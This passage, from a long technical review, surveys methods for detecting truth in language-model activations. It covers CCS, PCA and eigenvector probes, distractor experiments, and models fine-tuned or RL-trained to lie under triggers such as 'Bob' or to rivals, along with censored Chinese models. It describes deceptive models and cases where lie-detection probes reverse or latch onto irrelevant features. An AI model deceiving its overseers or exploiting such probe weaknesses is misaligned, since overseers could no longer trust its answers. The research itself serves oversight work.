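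All three probes use the contrast pairs. Once the content of the question and the effect of the final word have cancelled out, truth is often the largest remaining source of variation, so a method that simply picks out the largest source will find it. T0 is an exception, where the PCA probe did 12 points worse than CCS.

One might answer that the PCA probe uses consistency in disguise, and the mathematics gives this some support. Let X = w·x⁺ and Y = w·x⁻ be the scores of the two halves. The PCA probe chooses the w of length 1 that maximises

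Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

Because the means have been subtracted, E[X] and E[Y] are zero, and this becomes

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A pair with scores 1 and −1 contributes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, a pair with scores 1 and 0 contributes 1, and a pair with scores 1 and 1 contributes 0. EleutherAI, which published this decomposition in matrix form, concluded that the PCA probe is better motivated than it first appears.

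EleutherAI then gave the two parts separate weights and tested the resulting probes on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors in some contexts. Averaged over all layers, the confidence part improved the probes and the consistency part made them worse. An equal mix of the two, which is equivalent to the PCA probe, had an AUROC of 0.611, while the best settings, which had no consistency part, reached 0.648. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that consistency is the useful part.

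Fry and colleagues varied the balance in a different way. Their loss, again for a w of length 1, is

λ · mean of (X + Y)² − (1 − λ) · mean of (X − Y)²

The first term is zero when the two scores are opposite, and the second rewards a large distance between them. With λ = 0, the loss gives essentially the PCA probe. The researchers looked for the λ that gave the directions most similar to those of CCS. This λ was at least 0.9 for every model and dataset, so CCS behaves like a loss that mainly makes the scores opposite. The probes trained with this λ had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with the CCS probes, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. CCS probes from different random starts had a similarity of only 0.78 with each other.

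When they chose λ for accuracy instead, it was often close to zero, and the average accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS. Choosing λ this way requires the labels of the training questions, so the 75.6% is not a label-free result. The PCA probe has no λ, so its 73.1% is a fairer comparison. It was 8.7 points better than CCS on DeBERTa but 7.8 points worse on UnifiedQA's decoder, where the largest gap was on the Amazon reviews. CCS was a point ahead of the PCA probe in the original benchmark and two points behind in this one, so neither is clearly better.

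Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs and that the exact loss is not essential. Their evidence about the loss is direct, but their evidence about the contrast pairs is indirect, because all their label-free probes used contrast pairs and they made no comparison without them.

### CCS as an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed one term of the CCS loss at a time and trained probes on layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, with 30 random starts for each setting. On five datasets where CCS worked well, probes trained with only the confidence term averaged between 81% and 100%, while probes trained with only the consistency term averaged between 60% and 70%.

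This is the opposite of what one would expect if consistency explained the result and the confidence term only kept the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The researchers also used a symmetric confidence term, which is zero when either half gets a probability of 0 or 1 and does not require the two halves to get different answers.

The consistency term fails on its own because a probe can satisfy it without separating true statements from false ones. If the activations hardly vary along the probe's direction, every statement gets a probability near 0.5, so the two probabilities in each pair add up to about 1. The confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. On IMDB, probes trained with only the confidence term had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations.

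Schouten and Bloem therefore argue that what matters is whether the sum of the two scores is small relative to the scores themselves. One of their two versions of this idea, Difference-Relative Contrast (DRC), finds the w of length 1 that minimises

mean of (X + Y)² − mean of (X² + Y²) = 2 · mean of XY

This is low when the two scores are large and have opposite signs. It is also the last term of the variance formula above. The best w is an eigenvector of a matrix computed from the activations, meaning a vector that the matrix only stretches or flips. A computer can calculate it directly, so the result no longer depends on a random start.

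The table gives accuracies in percent, first for probes that read the activation at the answer, then for those that read it at the full stop after the answer. For CCS it shows the median over 30 random starts, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets. Some scores are below 50%, so the researchers cannot have kept whichever sign scored better on the test questions.

| Dataset | CCS, answer | PCA, answer | DRC, answer | CCS, full stop | PCA, full stop | DRC, full stop |
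|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 (100–100) | 100 | 100 | 92 (92–92) | 56 | 93 |
| Spanish translations | 99 (99–99) | 98 | 98 | 99 (99–99) | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 (99–99) | 99 | 99 | 98 (98–99) | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon | 94 (94–94) | 94 | 94 | 93 (92–93) | 53 | 93 |
| IMDB | 87 (86–88) | 87 | 87 | 88 (87–89) | 87 | 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 86 (84–87) | 82 | 84 | 93 (48–94) | 86 | 89 |
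| SNLI | 86 (49–90) | 77 | 82 | 85 (81–93) | 81 | 87 |
| COPA | 55 (51–68) | 54 | 53 | 47 (47–52) | 49 | 48 |
| RTE | 50 (46–61) | 49 | 50 | 57 (45–68) | 58 | 58 |

DRC matches CCS almost exactly where CCS is reliable, and usually scores between the worst and best CCS runs where CCS depends on its random start. DRC is therefore more convenient than CCS, but not more accurate. Schouten and Bloem compare only label-free probes, so their results do not show how much a supervised probe would improve on them.

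DRC's strong performance suggests that opposition between the two halves is useful after all, at least when the scores also have to be large. But any feature that differs between the halves produces this opposition, even if it is unrelated to truth. COPA, the dataset about likely causes and effects, is an example. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue measures how strong the contrast is along it. For Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, while for COPA, two are large compared with the rest.

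The researchers looked at the COPA questions with the most extreme scores along the first eigenvector and found that it tracked sentiment. For example, after "The host served dinner to his guests", the option that the guests went hungry scored 3.2 and the option that they were gracious scored −2.3. The second eigenvector predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly more often than the best of the 30 CCS runs. Identifying it as the better eigenvector required labels, but computing the eigenvalues does not. CCS tended to be unreliable on datasets with several large eigenvalues, so these can be a sign that the pairs differ in more than truth.

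### The last token and the layer

The PCA probe's accuracy depends heavily on which token's activations it reads. At the answer, it scored between 94% and 100% on number comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews, but at the full stop it was close to guessing on all three. Truth was still present at the full stop, but it was no longer the largest difference between the halves. Schouten and Bloem found that the second principal component was 97% accurate on cities and 92% on Amazon reviews, and the fourth was 94% accurate on number comparisons. In the original benchmark, the text always ended with the answer, which is where the PCA probe works best.

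Roger found a similar weakness in CCS on GPT-J by adding words after the answer. Adding a full stop made no difference, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" greatly reduced the accuracy of CCS on the last of the model's 28 layers. Logistic regression on the same activations was unaffected. The added words reduced the accuracy of CCS less when it used activations from eight layers earlier. On UnifiedQA, they had no effect at either depth.

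Roger tentatively suggests that the last layers of a left-to-right model keep mainly what helps predict the next token, which after a distracting phrase no longer includes whether the earlier statement was true. But this makes it hard to explain why logistic regression still worked, and Roger had no answer. The results on Llama 2 suggest that the information may remain in the last layer as one of the smaller differences between the halves. A supervised probe can use labels to find a small difference, while a label-free probe tends to settle on a large one.

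Without added words, CCS did about equally well at both depths, so reading the wrong layer does not explain GPT-J's 61.7% in the first benchmark. In *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang also investigated why CCS does poorly on left-to-right models, and they improved its performance. They added early-exit baselines, which use the model's own output step to convert an intermediate layer's activations into an answer. These baselines are useful for judging any probe on a middle layer, because the probe may outperform prompting because of the layer it reads and not because of its training.

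## When an irrelevant feature is added to the questions

If a label-free probe detects the largest difference between the halves of its contrast pairs, adding a large difference unrelated to truth should make it detect that instead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by changing the text of the questions but not the right answers. They compared CCS, the PCA probe, random probes, logistic regression and k-means, a label-free method that sorts the differences between halves into two clusters.

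The researchers used three models. T5-11B is the same T5 model used in the first benchmark, and T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of it trained further to follow instructions. Chinchilla-70B generates text from left to right, like GPT-J, but has more than ten times as many parameters. The researchers applied the probes to the encoder's output in the T5 models and to layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla. They chose the sign of each probe using the right answers, as usual. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the CCS run with the lowest loss.

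Logistic regression worked well in all the experiments, but its accuracy was measured on the questions it was trained on. Overfitting can inflate such scores, so they are not a reliable estimate of the best achievable accuracy. A replication on other models, described below, gives scores on held-out questions.

### A perfect loss for any split

Farquhar and colleagues first proved that the CCS loss cannot single out truth. Take any way of splitting the questions into two groups, such as those with an even number of words and those with an odd number. Now imagine a probe with the following outputs:

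- For an even question, the "Yes" half gets 1 and the "No" half gets 0.
- For an odd question, the "Yes" half gets 0 and the "No" half gets 1.

The probe assigns 1 to one half of every pair and 0 to the other, so its CCS loss is zero, the lowest possible. It answers "Yes" to every even-numbered question and "No" to every odd-numbered one. The same construction gives a zero-loss probe for each of the 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to answer 600 yes-no questions.

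Another theorem shows that for any CCS probe, even an imperfect one, and any choice of answers, a second probe can give those answers with the same loss. Wherever the first probe gives the opposite answer, the second replaces p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No". The loss stays the same if the confidence term is the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.1² in both cases. Farquhar and colleagues used this symmetric term in their experiments because the original one favours low probabilities for no good reason. With the original term, swapping p⁺ and p⁻ would change the answer without changing the loss.

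The theorems do not show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. They take the probe's outputs as given, but a linear probe has to compute them as a weighted sum of activations, and there may be no direction in the activations that separates even questions from odd ones. A linear probe with enough weights could memorise the split for its training questions, but it would then fail on new ones.

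The theorems show that a low loss does not prove a probe has found truth. The feature CCS finds depends on which features the model represents and how salient each one is, meaning how much the activations vary along its direction.

### "Banana" and "Shed"

In the simplest experiment, each text contained a film review from IMDB and a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of the text for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest, so both texts in a contrast pair ended in the same word.

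The unsupervised probes did well on Chinchilla without the extra words, but their accuracy on the reviews was about 50% when the words were added. The PCA probe and k-means had learned to detect which word came at the end. The results for CCS depended on its random initialization, and a substantial number of the 50 runs identified the word with 100% accuracy.

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, using 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. On the test questions, CCS averaged 53% and the PCA probe 51%, while logistic regression reached 94%. The activations still contained the truth despite the extra words, but the label-free probes no longer detected it.

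The added words did not always have this effect. On DBpedia, the PCA probe and k-means still did well on Chinchilla, where the first principal component corresponded to truth and the second to the added word. T5-FLAN-XXL was also more resistant, though some CCS runs on it learned the added word. On T5-11B, the label-free probes performed close to chance on DBpedia without the added words, although logistic regression could solve the task.

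### Why a "Banana" probe can have a low loss

The result is puzzling at first. A probe that detects "Banana" should give both halves of a pair the same probability, because both end in the same word. Its loss would then be 1, five times that of a probe that always outputs 0.4. Sam Marks raised this problem in the online discussion of the paper. Rohin Shah, one of its authors, replied that the probe detects a combination of the added word and the answer before it:

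| End of the text | Output of a probe for "Banana" | Output of the combined probe |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |

The combined probe gives the two halves of every pair opposite probabilities, so its loss is zero. It outputs "positive" whenever the text ends in "Banana" and "negative" whenever it ends in "Shed". This kind of combination is an exclusive or (XOR).

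The simplified model of contrast pairs used earlier needs one more term to describe this. Let dᵢ be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let u be the direction in which the model represents the combination. The activations are then

- cᵢ + e + sᵢt + dᵢu for the "positive" half,
- cᵢ − e − sᵢt − dᵢu for the "negative" half.

The added word itself is part of the content cᵢ, so it cancels when we take the difference. Subtracting the means removes e. If both signs are balanced, 2sᵢt + 2dᵢu remains. When t and u are at right angles, the PCA probe picks the longer one.

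This explanation requires the model to represent the combination along its own direction, which Marks found implausible because the combination seems useless to the model. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tested it on Llama 2 13B with statements about the locations of cities. Half of the statements were negated, and half began with "Alice:" while the rest began with "Bob:". A supervised probe could detect the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not", even after Marks subtracted the means of the negated and unnegated statements separately. Probes for every XOR in these experiments were perfectly or almost perfectly accurate, and Marks conceded that Shah was right. A commenter who tried a similar test on a different model got at most 75% accuracy for the XOR, compared with more than 90% for each of the two features.

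In Marks's data, the XOR was much less salient than the two features it combined. Those features appeared along the first and third principal components, and the XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. But contrast pairs remove both features, because the added word is the same in both halves of a pair and subtracting the mean cancels the effect of the answer. Even a weak XOR can therefore be the largest remaining difference between the halves.

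Deleting every such combination would not solve the problem, because truth in this task is also a combination of the review's sentiment and the answer. "The sentiment is positive" is true when the review is positive and false when it is negative.

### Alice's opinion, stated and implied

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would add "Banana" and "Shed" to a real dataset, and their other experiments use less artificial text. In one, the prompt describes Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review, the prompt gives Alice's opinion, randomly chosen to be either that the review is positive or that it is negative, and ends with the question "What do you think?"

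On Chinchilla, the label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the sentiment of the review. This happened at every layer the researchers tried. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause it in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but in T5-FLAN-XXL it took several. Logistic regression still worked, and in the replication on Mistral-7B it got 85% of the held-out questions right, compared with 68% for the PCA probe and 56% for CCS. The distraction was weaker in the replication, where only a few of the CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion, although their average accuracy on the reviews was poor.

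Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes on Chinchilla may have detected something simpler than Alice's beliefs, namely whether the word for her opinion matched the final word of the text. This would produce the same scores without any representation of what Alice believes.

The stated opinion had less influence on the models' answers. Laurito and colleagues tested zero-shot prompting, which Farquhar and colleagues did not. When they added Alice's opinion, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 68% to 59%, and Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, fell from 93% to 92%. A model that always copied Alice would have scored 50%.

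In another experiment, Alice's opinion on the question is only implied. The task is to choose the topic of a text from DBpedia, and half the texts are about companies. The prompt starts with three worked examples in which Alice chooses the topic. She is always right in the ordinary version, but in the modified version she gives wrong answers about companies, with the explanation that she dislikes capitalism. The researchers chose the sign of each probe using only the questions that were not about companies. Otherwise, a probe that got all the company questions wrong could have had its sign flipped, which would have made those answers count as correct.

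With the modified prompt, almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, while still doing well on other topics. The PCA probe, k-means and logistic regression remained accurate. On T5-FLAN-XXL, all the scores stayed high. On T5-11B, CCS was only about 60% accurate on other topics with either prompt, and seemed to have learned mainly whether a text was about a company.

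Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the failure on Mistral-7B or two other models. Most CCS probes were accurate, and none consistently predicted Alice's opinion. The researchers suspect that smaller models represent her implied opinion less clearly than Chinchilla does. Label-free probes also did better than zero-shot prompting in this experiment. The modified prompt reduced Mistral-7B's zero-shot accuracy on companies from 96% to 39%, and that of Llama 3 8B from 97% to 17%, but the PCA probe on Mistral-7B was 100% accurate.

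Burns and colleagues had hoped for a probe like this, one that stays accurate when the prompt leads the model to output something false. The result is weaker evidence about whether a probe is better than a well-chosen question, because the prompt asked the models to continue with what Alice would say, and "wrong" answers about companies were a sensible prediction. When the examples gave the models no reason to answer wrongly, they were almost always right.

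Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in label-free methods that check for more kinds of consistency, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. They also doubt that only a few such sets of beliefs need to be ruled out, since a model can better predict internet text by representing the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

### Three prompts for the same questions

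The same researchers also compared three prompts that someone might naturally choose, without adding a feature for the probes to detect. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The default prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The "literal" prompt begins with an instruction to interpret the question literally, research the answer carefully and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt states that a Professor Smith was given the same instruction.

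On Chinchilla, the label-free probes did poorly with the default prompt. They did better with the other two prompts, especially the PCA probe and k-means. Results on T5-11B were mostly at chance, and on T5-FLAN-XXL the differences between prompts were less systematic. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a probe for what the model knows should not depend on an instruction in the prompt. They see no principled way to decide which prompt brings out the model's knowledge.

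When Laurito and colleagues repeated this on TruthfulQA, the probes' accuracy varied too much to support a conclusion. They also considered many of its questions ambiguous, so they switched to CommonClaim, another collection of true and false statements, including common misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
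| Zero-shot | 72 | 71 | 65 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| PCA probe | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Logistic regression | 81 | 81 | 81 |

Which label-free method performs best depends on the prompt. With the default prompt, zero-shot prompting beats both label-free probes by 6 points. With the professor prompt, the PCA probe beats zero-shot prompting by 14 points and comes within 2 points of logistic regression. When each method uses its best prompt, the PCA probe leads by 7 points, but choosing the best prompt requires labels.

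With labels, a linear probe (logistic regression) could detect the truth in Mistral-7B equally well under all three prompts. This is some evidence against a possible objection to Farquhar and colleagues, that an instruction to avoid myths is relevant because it may change what the model computes about the question. The instruction seems mainly to have made truth more salient, which matters only to a probe that has to find it without labels.

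Salient features can also cause problems in ordinary datasets. In COPA, for example, the strongest contrast was sentiment. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested more realistic competing features, including political leaning and agreement with the user.

### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues repeated these experiments in order to test a repair. Their method, cluster normalisation, changes how the activations are prepared before training a label-free probe:

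1. For each contrast pair, average the activations of the two halves.
2. Sort these averages into clusters with an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "positive" halves from each "positive" half and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "negative" halves.
4. Train CCS or the PCA probe on the result.

In the simplified model, averaging the two halves of a pair leaves only cᵢ, because the other terms cancel. The added word is part of cᵢ, so the clustering can separate the "Banana" pairs from the "Shed" pairs without using the truth signal sᵢt. Within the "Banana" cluster, dᵢ is always +1, so the unwanted term dᵢu is the same in every pair and subtracting the cluster's means removes it. The truth signal remains because sᵢ varies between reviews.

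The researchers used the clusters only for training. They prepared the test questions in the usual way, with one mean for all "positive" halves and one for all "negative" halves, because they wanted a probe that also works on questions outside the clusters. The table gives average test accuracies for Mistral-7B in percent.

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 56 |
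| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77 | 77 |
| PCA probe | 51 | 68 |
| PCA probe with cluster normalisation | 81 | 69 |
| Logistic regression | 94 | 85 |

When random words are added to the questions, the method closes 59% of the gap between CCS and logistic regression, and 70% of the gap between the PCA probe and logistic regression. It also generally helps on the five other models. When Alice's opinion is added instead, the method improves CCS by 21 points but the PCA probe by only one, and it makes the probes worse on Phi-2, a predecessor of Phi-3.

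In the random-word experiment, Mistral-7B got 86% right with zero-shot prompting on the original prompt, more than either repaired probe. Laurito and colleagues could not test zero-shot prompting with the random words added, because those words come after the answer that the model has to give. For the same reason, a researcher who uses zero-shot prompting avoids the distraction altogether. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, the repaired CCS probe did much better than zero-shot prompting, getting 77% right compared with 59%.

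Cluster normalisation does not make the probes less sensitive to the prompt. On CommonClaim it changed the average accuracy of CCS by at most one point and did not change the PCA probe's scores. Laurito and colleagues say the method also cannot distinguish what a model knows from what a simulated character knows.

The method also depends on the average of each pair containing no information about the truth. The researchers think this holds in practice but needs more study. It could fail for film reviews, because the average still reflects the content of the review, including whether the review is positive. If the clustering separated positive reviews from negative ones, sᵢ would be constant within each cluster, and subtracting the means would remove the truth signal along with the distraction.

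## Models trained to give false answers

A misleading prompt is an unreliable way to test whether a probe can be more accurate than a model's own answers, because the prompt may not change those answers. In the first benchmark, a prefix of absurd answers clearly lowered accuracy on only one of six models. Researchers have more control when they fine-tune a model to give wrong answers under a known condition. They can then check whether a probe still identifies the right answers.

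### Alice and Bob

The "quirky" models, built for this purpose along with twelve datasets, are language models that answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when the name "Bob" does. If the error in arithmetic were always to add one, the model would accept 12 + 7 = 19 with "Alice" in the prompt and 12 + 7 = 20 with "Bob". Because Bob's errors follow a rule, the model can compute his answer as reliably as the true one, and a probe could detect either.

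In the hardest version of the test, researchers train a probe on Alice's easy questions and apply it to Bob's hard ones. This imitates the position of someone who can label only questions that people can check, in situations where the model seems honest, but wants to use the probe elsewhere.

Logistic regression on contrast pairs worked best, recovering 89% of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions. On this scale, 0% matches the AUROC of the model's own answers with Bob in the prompt, and 100% matches their AUROC with Alice. For example, if the model's AUROC were 0.95 with Alice and 0.15 with Bob, recovering 89% of the gap would give an AUROC of about 0.86, and recovering 75% would give 0.75. Probes worked best in the middle layers, where they usually tracked the model's internal representation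 of the correct answer rather than the answer it was about to output.

Anyone who knows the trigger can reach 100% without a probe by replacing "Bob" with "Alice". The benchmark is informative about cases where nobody knows how to turn off the false answers.

### What truthful examples leave open

On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same. A supervised probe trained only on these questions therefore gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or predict the model's output, so its training data doesn't favour either. On Bob's questions, a probe that detects the truth and one that predicts the output give opposite results.

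Jayabahu (2026) isolated this problem with a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1", and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change every time, so a probe cannot succeed by predicting the next letter.

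Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, until it gave every rival a false answer. A logistic-regression probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals at the final layer, averaged over three training runs, which means it ranked almost every pair of rival questions backwards. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label in both cases, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

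When the user is a rival, the game always prescribes the opposite of the true answer, so scores with an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth have an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low AUROC alone can't establish whether the model still represented the truth, but the second probe shows that it did.

The ally-trained probes worked perfectly at some earlier layers and reversed only at later ones, which fits the finding that the middle layers were best in quirky models. A researcher cannot tell from a high score on truthful examples whether a probe will reverse when the model gives false answers. Jayabahu also instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using several wordings of the instruction. With one wording, two probes both classified new ally questions perfectly. On rival questions, the probe trained with that wording had an AUROC of 0.080, while the probe trained with a different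 wording had an AUROC of 0.986.

The result also matters for choosing the sign of a label-free probe. If researchers keep whichever sign scores better on the test questions, a score of 0.006 becomes 0.994, and a probe that tracks the model's false answers appears to track the truth very well. Researchers can avoid this mistake by choosing the sign on Alice's questions and keeping it for Bob's.

Training on both kinds of context is a partial solution. It requires labelled examples of the model giving false answers, which are unavailable if nobody has caught it doing so. In Jayabahu's experiment, it also doubled the number of training examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the two sets of labels. And because the prompt contains the secret bit, the successful probe may just detect a stored copy of that bit.

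To check this last possibility, Jayabahu had Gemma work out the bit by comparing two quantities. When the model was instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both contexts was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. When the bit was stated instead, the probe could read it by layer 4. This is evidence that a probe can detect something the model has computed. But no model learned to deceive rivals reliably in this version, so it does not reproduce the main experiment.

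### Which probes can be compared

An ordinary supervised probe reads the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has given an answer. A probe on contrast pairs reads the activation after one of the two answers has been added to the text. These activations contain different information because the model is computing its output at the end of the prompt but processing a particular answer at the answer token.

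Quirky models were fine-tuned on what to output at the end of the prompt. EleutherAI points out that the activations at an added answer are therefore outside the fine-tuning distribution. This could make the truth harder to detect there, or the training to give false answers could have less effect on those activations.

Probes on contrast pairs are also scored differently from probes on single prompts. EleutherAI found that good performance often required subtracting the score of one half of a contrast pair from that of the other, which a single prompt doesn't allow. If logistic regression on contrast pairs beats logistic regression on single prompts, labels cannot explain the lead, because both methods use them. Comparing supervised and label-free probes on the same contrast pairs, scored in the same way, would measure the value of labels.

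EleutherAI made such a comparison with a method called VINC-S, short for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. It looks for the direction w of length 1 that maximises

α · confidence + β · invariance + γ · consistency + σ · supervision

Here α, β, γ and σ are weights that the researcher chooses. Confidence and consistency are the two parts of the PCA probe described earlier, which gives them equal weight. The other two are new:

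- Invariance is high when different paraphrases of a statement get similar scores, as they should if the probe detects truth.
- Supervision is proportional to (w·(m₁ − m₀))², where m₁ is the mean activation of true statements and m₀ that of false ones.

With only the supervision term, the best w points along m₁ − m₀, which gives the difference-in-means probe, a simple alternative to logistic regression. This probe and the PCA probe are therefore versions of one formula, applied to the same activations.

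The researchers trained the probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The table adds a score for difference-in-means to the two given earlier. All three are AUROCs averaged over all layers and datasets, with paraphrases in a standard format.

| Probe | Terms used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | confidence, without consistency | 0.648 |
| Difference-in-means | supervision only | 0.63 |
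| PCA probe | confidence and consistency | 0.611 |

The supervised difference-in-means probe beats the label-free PCA probe by only about 0.02. Labels were also not clearly responsible for the best scores. Combining invariance with supervision worked no better, and perhaps slightly worse, than combining it with confidence, which uses no labels. Paraphrase invariance may have helped a little.

All these scores are low partly because they average over layers where no probe works well. EleutherAI also tested the probes at the "earliest informative layer", the first layer where the AUROC on questions similar to the training questions gets 95% of the way from 0.5 to its maximum. If the maximum is 0.90, this is the first layer to reach 0.88. Choosing this layer requires labels, but only for Alice's questions, and the method tends to pick layers before the model has settled on its output. At the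 chosen layer, nearly every setting with a full confidence term worked well, so the exact mixture made little difference.

EleutherAI concluded that VINC-S had not convincingly improved on difference-in-means or the PCA probe, and described the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful. That seems right, because the best settings beat difference-in-means by less than 0.02, and the researchers identified those settings by their scores on Bob's questions, which requires labels for those questions. A better supervised method might also gain more from the same labels, since difference-in-means uses them only to compute two averages.

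### Models that deny facts they know

Models trained to err whenever a prompt contains a name may not resemble models that give false answers for other reasons. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models trained to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. These models often refuse to answer or make false claims, but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have learned the facts.

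The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generate questions about twelve subjects, and used 90 that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B tended to answer inaccurately in their tests. They collected over 1,500 relevant facts from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, and checked them with a Google model. They then tried to get honest answers from Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and to detect false ones.

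For the first task, they scored answers from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. With ordinary questions, the larger model averaged 42.8 and the smaller one 17.2, compared with 94.0 for GPT-4.1 mini. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for honest or neutral answers raised the scores only to 52.3 and 19.8. Two less direct kinds of prompting worked better:

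- Few-shot prompting with 16 general questions and the model's own correct answers raised the scores to 66.1 and 25.8. Much of this effect may come from filling the context, because random chat exchanges also helped.
- Dropping the chat format and having the model continue a document raised them to 62.9 and 34.8. The document shows a "censored Chinese AI" evading the question, and ends where an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer.

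The second kind of prompt also raised the score of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, from 15.3 to 82.6. So the false answers depended heavily on how the researchers prompted the models.

The researchers used probes in the second task, which was to decide whether a reply the model had already given was truthful. They compared the probes with two ways of asking the model itself. In "classification", they showed the model its own reply as if another model had written it and asked it to judge the reply's accuracy. In "confession", they continued the conversation and asked whether the last reply had contained anything inaccurate or biased. They also tried both methods on versions of the models fine-tuned on general examples of honesty.

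All the probes were supervised and used logistic regression. They were trained on 306 pairs in which the assistant's statement was identical, but the user had asked for honesty in one half of the pair and deception in the other. CCS instead uses contrast pairs in which the question stays the same and the answer changes.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of untruthful replies flagged and the percentage of truthful replies not flagged. Random guessing gives 50%. The brackets show the percentage of untruthful replies flagged, then the percentage of truthful replies wrongly flagged.

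| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Classification by GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8 (89.8, 6.1) | 96.3 (99.1, 6.5) |
| Classification | 86.3 (80.9, 8.3) | 83.2 (95.5, 29.0) |
| Confession | 75.3 (77.6, 27.0) | 34.4 (20.5, 51.6) |
| Classification after honesty training | 79.8 (84.3, 24.8) | 85.8 (94.3, 22.6) |
| Confession after honesty training | 61.1 (77.3, 55.1) | 63.1 (76.1, 50.0) |
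| Supervised probe | 71.3 (85.7, 43.0) | 82.7 (68.7, 3.2) |

Classification beat the probe by 15 points on the larger model. On the smaller model the two scored about the same, given classification's standard error of 4.4 points. Asking the smaller model for a confession was worse than guessing, because it confessed more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones. A researcher who tried only the confession question would have concluded that the probe was far better than asking the model.

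The probe's cut-off may partly explain its deficit on the larger model. Casademunt and colleagues set the cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, but the probe flagged 43% of the truthful replies about censored subjects. A different cut-off might have given better accuracy with the same scores. However, the researchers had used labelled validation data to choose the layer and the wording of the instructions from many combinations, and the selected probes were still weak. Their AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.606 for the larger model and 0.527 for the smaller one. It is unclear why the smaller model's probe reached 82.7% on censored subjects when it was so close to chance on TruthfulQA.

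Jayabahu cautions that the labels in this kind of training data record which instruction the user gave, which a probe can detect without detecting lies. In one test, probes could tell honest from deceptive instructions even when the replies stated no answer.

Both the censored and the quirky models can give a false answer while their activations contain information about the true one. The results seem to conflict on whether a probe is better than asking the model, but the experiments used different questions. The quirky models' baseline was their answer with "Bob" in the prompt, which corresponds to a censored model's ordinary reply. Classification instead asks a censored model for a second judgement in a setting where the censorship apparently has less influence, much as replacing "Bob" with "Alice" would restore a quirky model's correct answers. The supervised probes also had different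 advantages, because those for the quirky models were trained on easier examples of the same task, while those for the censored models were trained on unrelated statements.

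## Simple factual statements: where asking can match or beat a probe

Whether "The city of Mâcon is located in France" is true doesn't depend on how a dataset's makers choose their categories, so a supervised probe has fewer labelling conventions to learn for statements like this than for news topics. Such statements are also easy to ask a model about. Probes still did far better than prompts on some older models. But on statements about cities, asking Qwen-2.5-14B, a chat model from 2024, worked better than three common supervised probes on its activations.

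### One direction for many kinds of statement

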